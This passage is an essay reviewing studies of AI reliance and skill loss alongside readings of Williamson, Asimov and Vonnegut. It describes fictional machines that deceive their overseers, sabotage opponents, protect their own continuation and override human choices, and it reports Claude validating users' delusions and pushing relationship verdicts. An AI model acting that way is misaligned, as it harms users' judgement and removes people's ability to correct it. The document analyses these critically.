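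The Polish study shows that doctors did worse without the tool, but even if the AI caused the whole drop, they may not have lost skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who expect help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work alone. Nobody tested whether the doctors' detection rates recovered after they had worked without the AI for a while.

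People in aviation have worried about the same problem for longer. Bainbridge describes simulator experiments from 1981 in which the effect of the autopilot depended on the situation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot was presumably handling for them. In emergencies with the aircraft itself, they reported planning more, perhaps because they no longer had to steer.

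In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested for skill loss by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade. The mental kind may matter more in a real failure, because a pilot who doesn't realise that an instrument is wrong can fly in the wrong direction despite good manual control. But the sample was small, and without earlier scores for the same pilots, the study can't show how much ability each of them had lost.

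### Learners with the answers to hand

The doctors and pilots in these studies learnt their skills before the machines arrived, or at least apart from them, but students are still learning theirs. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people still forming one. Fan points out that most data on how people use AI comes from skilled workers, while most experiments on learning use students and novices. A company's record of faster work therefore cannot show whether its trainees are learning.

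*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the most influential school experiment. About a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. The control group had only the textbook and their notes.

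During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the control group and the GPT Tutor group 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while Knowledge at Wharton reports that the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. Bastani and colleagues think that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without learning to solve them.

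Judged by practice scores alone, both AI groups looked far ahead. The GPT Tutor students more than doubled the control group's practice scores but did not do detectably better on the exam, so scores that students achieve with AI are close to useless as a measure of learning. The hints seem to have removed the harm, though Fan cautions that the lack of a detectable deficit only suggests this. The harm was a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, because the students were still studying the material for the course and had no settled skill to lose.

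In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that those with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

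Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of people using the assistant. Those who had it write all the code or repeatedly fix it averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, roughly the score of the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learnt partly by running into more errors and solving them. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little commercial reason to want this result. But the quiz came minutes after the task, and the 24 people whose use of AI they classified fell into six groups of between two and seven, too small to support firm conclusions about any one way of using AI.

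The people in Trio's two groups were learning something new, whereas Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on something they had learnt at school. In the first of three experiments, 354 online volunteers worked through fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more alone. Those who had used it solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20%, against 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

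This first gap was probably too large, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed many weak solvers from the control group, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by asking for the answers. A second experiment, with 667 volunteers, instead screened people with a short test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

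These results can't mean that people had lost an old skill, because adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. One explanation is that the control group had warmed up by doing a dozen problems themselves, while many in the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people who get instant answers come to expect them and lose the habit of struggling. That may be right, but the volunteers earned the same few dollars whatever they scored, and people may give up more easily on a task like that than on their job. The experiments show that people did worse a few minutes after losing the tool.

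### What separates good use from bad

In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked it for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This difference, like the one among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, may suggest that AI harms only people who let it do the thinking, but it does not prove this.

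The volunteers chose how to use the AI, which makes the results hard to interpret. Those who had it but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% of the control group. An AI they didn't use is unlikely to have taught them mathematics. They were probably keener or more able to begin with, although the groups had scored much the same on the test beforehand. People who asked for hints may differ in the same way from those who asked for answers. To find out whether asking for hints helps, researchers have to assign people at random to a tool that gives only hints, as Bastani and colleagues did.

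The clearest case of AI improving unaided knowledge comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with ordinary AI assistants and some without. They all then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Students who had been given AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, which would put an average student ahead of about six in ten of those without it, and the gain remained a week later. Essay quality changed little.

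Much of the difference from the Turkish result may come from what the students were learning. The undergraduates were taking in facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain as well as many textbooks, while the schoolchildren were learning a procedure that takes practice. The undergraduates used off-the-shelf tools, so built-in safeguards can't explain their gain. Fan reports that the gain was concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and that those who used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it. The students again chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

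Other experiments have used the machine as a coach. Kumar and colleagues (2026), whose trial Fan summarises, had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and advised them. Participants improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect, and the cognitive work stayed with the learner, as Bainbridge would have wished. In a study of 117 people by Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025), those who wrote essays with help from ChatGPT got better marks but gained no more knowledge than the others. They also spent less effort checking their own work, a habit the researchers call "metacognitive laziness".

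Holding back help does not always work either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared feedback that told students what to change with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work. Many of the others seem not to have known how to act on the prompts. A tutor can fail learners by doing the work for them or by leaving them stuck, and how much help is too much probably depends on how much they already know.

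### How long the harm lasts

Most of these tests took place within minutes or hours of people losing access to the AI. The longest delay in Fan's review is from Barcaui (2025), which gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. This is good evidence that a failure to learn can last for weeks, at least if nothing is done to correct it. It is not evidence that AI destroys existing knowledge, because the students had not known the material beforehand.

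Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve for them. Their results rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, as one would expect if some of them were handing in ChatGPT's answers. But nobody assigned the students to use ChatGPT, and other things changed in the same years, including how schools responded to it.

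Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim about whole populations, because the experiments are too small and the large datasets do not record what people can do alone. Liang and colleagues reviewed 56 studies and found that learners did best when they kept a high degree of control, but only 21% of the studies met a minimum standard for number of participants.

Several randomised experiments show that people who lose access to an AI tool can do worse than people who never had it, and that learners who rely on AI for answers can fail to learn. Contractor and Reyes's study of undergraduates shows that neither result is inevitable. None of the studies shows a lasting loss of a skill that people had already mastered. The study of Polish doctors comes closest, but nobody has reported whether they regained their skills. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced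 people to work with AI for months, then have them work without it for several weeks and measure whether they returned to their old standard.

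## Machines that decide for our own good: Williamson and Asimov

The people in those experiments did worse because researchers took their machine away or because it had kept them from learning. That problem does not arise in two science fiction stories, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where the machines never break down and their makers built them to protect people. Both stories appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction*, and both raise the question of whether people lose anything that matters when machines make good decisions for them.

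### Robots that forbid every risk

Underhill sells Mechanicals, simple robots that do menial jobs, in the small town of Two Rivers. On his way home he finds a rival shop staffed by small black robots that call themselves humanoids. They soon spread through the town, working for nothing, and they replace the police officers and bank tellers and drive Underhill out of business.

The humanoids follow one rule, the Prime Directive, which is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When somebody orders a humanoid to let him do something risky, obeying him conflicts with guarding him, and the humanoids always guard him. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so the humanoids end up watching every action. They forbid suicide and, according to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*, the book that reprints the story with its sequel, "anything dangerous, exciting, or new".

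Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. Sledge had discovered a new physical force, and people used it in a war that destroyed his planet. In his grief he built robots to look after humanity and made sure that nobody could ever turn them to harmful ends. When he saw what they were doing, he could not change them either. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home base with a beam and fail.

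The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain. He wakes up cheerful, remembers nothing of his past and says he is happy in their care. Underhill, who has seen what happens to people who object, hurriedly tells them that he is perfectly happy too. They drive him home, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

Sledge's mistake was reasonable. He had watched people misuse a powerful invention, so he built the next one, the humanoids, to resist interference. But the feature that would stop a tyrant from taking them over also stops Sledge from correcting them. Anyone who designs a powerful protective machine faces this choice, because if people can correct the machine, the wrong person might change it.

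The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm they must remove, so they operate on people who complain about them. As a result, people cannot learn from their neighbours whether the arrangement is any good, because those who still mind pretend not to, as Underhill does, and the rest have had the operation. Forster's Vashti was content because her rulers had spent generations killing anyone likely to rebel. The humanoids produce the same contentment much faster, through surgery, and with kinder intentions.

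Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, written for a libertarian society that gave Williamson's story a prize in 2018, treats the story as part of a conversation among science fiction writers through their stories. It does seem to answer Asimov, who had published most of his early robot stories by 1947. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains that Asimov thought the fear of robots was mostly ignorance and superstition, and named it "the Frankenstein complex". Williamson's humanoids are dangerous because they are so eager to help, though they have no wish to destroy anyone.

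Williamson later traced the feeling behind the story to his infancy on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. He said in 1991 that he had felt overprotected by people he could not hate, because he loved them. Parents keep a baby in a crib for its safety, but most let it out because they can see that a child who never falls never learns to walk. The humanoids consider only the risk, not what a person gains by taking it.

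A reader could therefore dismiss the story as a warning about a badly written rule. A better Prime Directive might let adults take any risk they understood, or any that endangered nobody else. Williamson gives no reason why benevolent machines would have to be as crude as his. But a subtler machine would still decide which risks were worth taking, and people would still have to live with its decisions. Asimov imagined such machines.

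### Computers that keep their plans to themselves

In "The Evitable Conflict" the year is 2052, and Stephen Byerley has just begun his second term as World Co-ordinator. A giant computer, called a Machine, manages the economy in each of the Earth's four regions. War and hunger have ended, but Byerley is worried because the Machines have begun to make small mistakes. A few industries produce too much or too little, and some projects run late.

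Byerley questions the officials in charge of the four regions and notices that the mistakes have hurt several people and companies connected with the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects that the Society's members are disobeying the Machines' instructions to make the Machines look unreliable, and he wants to suppress the group. He explains his suspicion and his plan to Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who appears in many of Asimov's stories.

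Calvin tells him that suppression is pointless. The Machines know that people sometimes ignore them, and they allow for it in their next calculation, so disobedience could not have caused the errors. She concludes that the Machines made the errors on purpose. Each error made an opponent lose a little money or influence, enough to make him harmless. Asimov's robots obey the First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Calvin believes that the Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole. Humanity needs the Machines, so they protect themselves while hurting as few people as little as they can. They have told nobody, because people who knew would be angry and resist.

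Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one. People have always been at the mercy of the economy and the natural world, and scarcity forced most of their choices on them. The Machines understand these forces and can manage the Earth's resources better than people ever did, so people no longer need to fight over them.

Asimov lets Calvin have the last word, but her evidence is weak. She sees that opponents of the Machines suffer losses, but Byerley's theory of sabotage would also explain this, as would a real fault that happened to affect their firms or a group of officials who had learnt to feed the Machines false figures. Once she assumes that every error is deliberate, no error can count against the Machines. The world's safety then depends on her being right that the First Law still works in computers whose reasoning is too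 complicated for anyone to check.

### Is anything lost if the results are good?

Calvin defends the Machines by claiming that people never controlled their future and so have nothing to lose, and that the Machines will manage it better.

Her first claim is partly true. A medieval farmer had little control over the price of grain and none over the rain. But his descendants gained some control by digging drainage ditches, breeding hardier crops and forming governments that stored grain against bad years. People in 2052 may have no less control than the farmer did, but on Calvin's account they can no longer gain more, because the Machines detect and defeat any serious attempt to take control back.

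The second claim assumes that everyone would agree on what "better" means. Nearly everyone would agree that preventing famine is better. But suppose half a region wants to work less and live more cheaply, while the other half wants to work harder and travel to the stars. No calculation can find the right answer, because the two halves want different things. Whatever a Machine chooses, it makes a political decision, and the losing side will not know that a decision was made.

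Calvin's defenders could fairly reply that most people already leave the economy to strangers. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and they don't feel robbed of their agency. People care much more about choosing their own work, friends and dinner, and as far as the story shows, they still can. This is a good reason to find Asimov's world, where the Machines decide how much steel to make, less alarming than Williamson's, where the humanoids decide what Underhill may do in his own house. But a government can dismiss a central bank's governor, and newspapers can find out what he did, while neither is possible with a Machine.

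Philosophers call it paternalism when someone overrides a person's choice for that person's own good. Whether people lose anything when paternalism works depends partly on why they value choosing. If they value it only because they usually know best what suits them, they would have no reason to object to a machine that knew better. If they also value having chosen, a good result is not quite as good when somebody else picked it. A man who proposes marriage after years of indecision would probably not thank a computer that had arranged the same marriage for him, though he might be grateful to one that had chosen his insurance. Most people seem to hold both views and apply them to different parts of life, which is one reason readers disagree about the benevolent Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's novels.

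### Refusing, reversing and noticing

Machines can influence a person's life in several ways, some of which leave the person far more agency than others. Suppose a phone app advises a woman with a painful knee to have an operation, and she decides to try exercises first. She keeps control of the decision throughout.

Now suppose that a hospital's program puts her at the bottom of the waiting list. She did not make this decision, but she can see it and appeal to a doctor with the power to move her up. Her agency depends on whether the appeal works and how long it takes. If her knee is beyond repair by the time the doctor replies, she had no practical way to reverse the decision.

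In a third case, the program calculates that the operation does little good for patients like her and removes it from the options it shows her doctor. The doctor prescribes exercises, and the woman does them. She may be better off, but she has nothing to refuse and no reason to appeal, because as far as she knows, nobody has decided anything.

Underhill can see every decision the humanoids make about him but cannot reverse any of them. In Asimov's world, the Machines formally only issue instructions, which executives can ignore, but the Machines have already allowed for that, and nobody knows what they are really doing. Underhill's position is more miserable, but that of Asimov's citizens may be harder to escape, because Underhill at least knows what he would have to fight.

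Today's chatbots mostly give advice that people can refuse. This ought to make them the safest of these cases, as long as people weigh the advice before they take it. Researchers have recently started to check whether people do.

### Taking the machine's word for it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from "offloading", in which a person hands a limited task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to schoolwork.

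Shaw and Nave tested people on seven puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Without telling them, the researchers had used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer on a random half or so of the puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong one on the others, with a short explanation either way.

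In the first experiment, 359 people came to a laboratory. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people who had worked alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the available advice was false.

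The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether payment and immediate feedback would make them more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those where they had the chatbot but did not use it.

| Experiment | Working alone | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
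|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback made people more sceptical. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, against 20% without the rewards and feedback. But they also did much better when working alone, so a chatbot that gave wrong answers still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for people who had nothing at stake. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone in this experiment, but it suggests that rewards and feedback did not stop bad advice from hurting people's performance. Shaw and Nave gave the two together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

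In the second experiment, 485 people solved the puzzles either at leisure or with 30 seconds for each. The time limit cut the score of people working alone from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, frequent users of the chatbot scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People in a hurry therefore have the most to gain from good advice, but bad advice can greatly lower their scores.

People accepted four-fifths of the chatbot's wrong answers, but that figure overstates the harm. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and people working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in correct answers, about 14 points in the first experiment, is a better measure.

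The experiments also can't show what participants were thinking. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing looks the same in the data as someone who copied the answer. It may be sensible to trust a chatbot that is usually right, and participants had no reason to suspect that someone had rigged this one. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Deferring to a better judge can be the best choice, though a person who does it habitually may not notice when the judge gets worse. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of Shaw and Nave's business school, presents their theory as showing that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles with known answers can't support a claim that broad.

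People who don't know the answer can also say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong, and they say nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. If it is, AI advice could make people less likely to refuse it, because those who have already accepted an answer have no reason to look further, as they might if they thought "I don't know".

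### What people let Claude decide

People also ask chatbots about decisions that, unlike puzzles, may have no right answer, such as whether to leave a husband or confront a boss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

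They wanted to find conversations that might leave people "situationally disempowered". Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, so that she acts on a false belief. It might press her to put economic growth above nature, against her own values. Or, short of time, she might have it write her comment to the authorities, and the comment might not reflect her views. The researchers call these distortions of reality, value judgements and actions.

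A single conversation rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly counted the potential for distortion. A doctor has this potential with a patient because he controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it, though most doctors do no harm with it. Each conversation got a rating from "none" to "severe" for each of the three distortions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases every day. The other two kinds were rarer but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

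Milder cases were much more common in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the distortions. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. People seem to hand over their judgement most often on questions that depend heavily on their own values.

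In the summaries, some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to break up with them. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that intelligence services were following them. Claude seldom made up the falsehoods itself, and usually endorsed an idea the user had proposed, which the user then built on.

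The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it immediately, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice do not go back and tell it.

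A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than other conversations. When conversations showed signs of regret, ratings were well below average. But people who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false. In this they resemble Sledge after his operation, although they were free to end the conversation.

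Developers use human preferences to train chatbots, which could push later models towards flattery and ready-made verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, programs that score replies by how much people would like them. They used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

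In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may be giving feedback.

Their method has other limits. They saw only single conversations from one company's product and could not follow anyone over time. They report that the AI rater came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a generous standard on a scale with only four levels. The rater also made some plain mistakes, such as flagging conversations as cases of users submitting to Claude's authority when the users were making Claude call them "Master". The results are a good guide to which kinds of conversation need attention, but they don't give a reliable count of them.

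By their definition, someone can also be empowered in prison, if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. Oddly, this makes Underhill fairly empowered while robots run his whole life, because until the end he understands exactly what is happening and hates it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say they study individual conversations, and that a world which leaves people fewer and fewer options is a separate and more lasting problem. The definition gives a different result for Asimov's citizens, who live well and choose freely in private but have false beliefs about who is running the economy.

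The remedies can also be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues would like chatbots to help users work out their own values before giving verdicts. But a woman who asks for a straight answer about whether to leave her boyfriend may not welcome being asked how she feels about love. The researchers concede that the high ratings might show a lasting human desire to defer to others. If a company overrides that desire because it thinks its customers will be better off, it is doing in a very small way what the humanoids do. Unlike Underhill, though, its customers can argue with it or use another chatbot, and some of the researchers' proposals, such as telling users about the drawbacks beforehand, leave the choice with them.

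They also accept that when someone is in acute crisis, prompt help and support should take precedence over empowerment. Few people would disagree, which suggests that Williamson's humanoids are monstrous because they treat every moment of every life as an emergency, not because they ban suicide.

### Feeling more capable

Beyond a thumbs-up, few users in the Claude data were asked what they thought they were gaining. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. The participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed each of them for about two hours in their homes and offices between April and June 2025. Google paid for the study and employs four of its nine authors.

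Participants most commonly said that AI had increased their agency, in both small and large ways. One man used it to identify a part he needed to mend a door. A flight attendant in her forties became a DJ. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed that drafting her emails with AI had won her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay.

These gains mattered more to people than the chatbots' mistakes did. Rhonda, a business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to do it herself. She kept using it, and credited it with helping her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She said it had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in some investment advice was equally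 relaxed, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Some of the same people were afraid of becoming dependent on AI. Travis, who was delighted with the help he got analysing data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. Valerie used the time AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, but worried that it was too convenient and that she might stop improving herself. These worries did not make them plan to use AI less.

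The gains felt largest to people whose lives were least stable. Angela, who worked several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her trainer, her adviser and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used his for paperwork and thought of it as a tool. Sharma and colleagues similarly found more potential for distortion in conversations with more vulnerable users. People with little other support may benefit most from a machine that is always available, but they also have the fewest friends to tell them when it is wrong.

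It is unclear whether these gains are real. One participant, Sarah, linked her decision to leave an unfaithful boyfriend to her use of AI, and the study lists this among the reported benefits. If a chatbot had told her that he was worthless and that she must go, Sharma and colleagues would have flagged the conversation as a risk to her judgement. Both studies could be right about the same break-up. The interviews record how she felt afterwards, and the Claude study would have recorded how the advice was given, but neither could establish whether she would have left anyway or whether leaving was right.

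Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken later ability. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong half the time still made people more confident, which is a reason to take this seriously. Beacock and colleagues' sample also leans towards satisfied users, because it included only people who used chatbots daily and left out anyone who had tried one, felt worse and given it up.

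Very few participants felt that AI had given them more influence over institutions or society. They could write better job applications or ask a child's doctors sharper questions, but most were sceptical about what AI would do to the world, and they did not expect to have any say in it. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about its effects and said, "I can't stop it."

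## Vonnegut's "Player Piano" and life without needed work

Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), is about people who have lost their jobs to machines. They have houses, televisions and enough to eat, but many of them are miserable.

### A country that can do without most of its people

The story takes place in the United States ten years after a third world war. While most Americans were away fighting, managers and engineers built automatic factories that needed only a few workers, and they kept the factories when the soldiers came home. A giant computer, EPICAC XIV, calculates how many refrigerators the country should make and which books people should read. Young people who score high enough on tests become engineers and managers. The rest can join the army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a make-work scheme whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. In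 one scene, about forty of them show up to fix a small hole in the road.

The title refers to a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. Years before the story begins, engineers at the factory in Ilium, New York, chose a machinist named Rudy Hertz, recorded the movements of his hands, and used the recording to run the lathes without him. Rudy is still proud that they chose him. When he meets one of those engineers in a bar, he starts the player piano in the engineer's honour and says that you can "almost see a ghost sitting there". The engineer, Paul Proteus, now manages the whole factory and can't explain why he is unhappy.

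Meanwhile a foreign spiritual leader, the Shah of Bratpuhr, is touring the country. His guides assure him that the road crews are free citizens, but he keeps calling them *takaru*, his people's word for slaves. They take him to a typical family, whose appliances finish the housework in moments. The washing machine is broken, so the wife washes the clothes by hand, and she doesn't mind because it gives her something to do. The Shah wants to ask EPICAC what people are for.

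Proteus drifts into the Ghost Shirt Society, a rebel group that wants his famous name more than his opinions. Its revolt succeeds in Ilium for a few hours, but the crowd goes further than the leaders planned, smashing every machine it can find, useful or not. With the army surrounding the town, people begin repairing things from the wreckage. Bud Calhoun, who lost his job because he invented a machine to do it, fixes an orange soda vending machine, and the leaders give themselves up.

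In *Sensational Implications*, Morse finds bitter irony in the repair of the soda machine. He thinks Calhoun has become a slave of the machine, too fond of a particular device to ask what it is for, and is about to put himself out of work again. This reading is fair, but it leaves out how much the repairers enjoy themselves. For an hour or two, the town has a problem that only they can fix, which they have wanted for years. Unfortunately, doing the job well also means they will run out of work sooner.

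### Unwanted rather than comfortable

Unlike the helpless people in Forster and Wells, the displaced workers of Ilium still have their abilities and can rebuild machinery from scrap. They also don't love their easy life. Vashti adores her room and the Eloi play all day, while Vonnegut's people drink, watch television and feel ashamed.

Giving up comfort does not cure the unhappiness in *Player Piano*, because people there are unhappy at not being needed. Proteus buys a run-down farm, much as Kuno exercises in his cell in Forster's "The Machine Stops". But the country already has more than enough food, so a man who farms for his own satisfaction is still not needed. He cannot change this through private effort, because being needed depends on other people.

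Vonnegut got the idea for "Player Piano" from a machine he saw at General Electric, where he worked after the Second World War. It followed instructions on punched cards and cut metal parts as well as most machinists, who were then among the best paid in the world. He said in 1973 that letting a little box make the decisions "wasn't a vicious thing to do", but that it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs. In this version of the fear, people may keep their skills and suffer no physical hardship, yet lose their purpose because nobody needs their work.

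### Wiener's warning

Much of the economic reasoning in the novel comes from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vonnegut names him in the first chapter, where Proteus explains that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. A third, in which machines do the thinking, is about to begin.

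Wiener had set out the argument in *Cybernetics* (1948). He expected good carpenters and mechanics to survive the first revolution and good scientists and administrators the second. But once the second was complete, he wrote, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared the automatic machine to a slave. Both cost an employer only their upkeep, so anyone who competes with either has to accept similar terms. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. Vonnegut turns the comparison with slaves into a comic scene with the Shah's *takaru*. Morse cites the critic David Hughes, who traces Vonnegut's debt to the 1950 edition of Wiener's book, which Wiener toned down four years later.

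Wiener also acted on his opinions. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, warning that factories with almost no workers might arrive within ten or twenty years and saying he had refused to advise a company on the machinery. Two years earlier he had publicly declined to give an aircraft company researcher his wartime paper on controlled missiles. In *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, Strand identifies this refusal as the inspiration for an early Vonnegut story about a scientist who defies the military.

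The mass unemployment Wiener forecast did not come. In 1969, twenty years after his letter to Reuther, the American unemployment rate was 3.5%. Machines took over many tasks, but they also made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that still needed workers. Wiener's comparison with slavery holds only if a machine can do nearly everything an ordinary person could do for pay, and do it for less than the person needs to live on. No machine of the 1960s came close to meeting that condition. His forecast was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't show the condition can never be met.

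His remedy was a society that valued people for something other than what they could buy or sell. He gave few details, but the idea implies that machines can make people worthless only in a society that measures them by their wages.

### Harari's "useless class"

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari revived the argument for the age of AI in *Homo Deus* (2016). He foresaw a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed, because machines could do whatever they might learn to do. He considers the past a poor guide because when machines took over physical work, people could move to cognitive work. If machines now take over cognitive work too, he knows of no third kind of ability that people could turn to.

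Harari assumes that people pay only for results. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human champions and take lessons from human teachers. Some work may survive because customers want a person to do it. It is hard to say how many jobs that would include, but Rudy Hertz's is probably not one of them, since customers don't care who made a gear.

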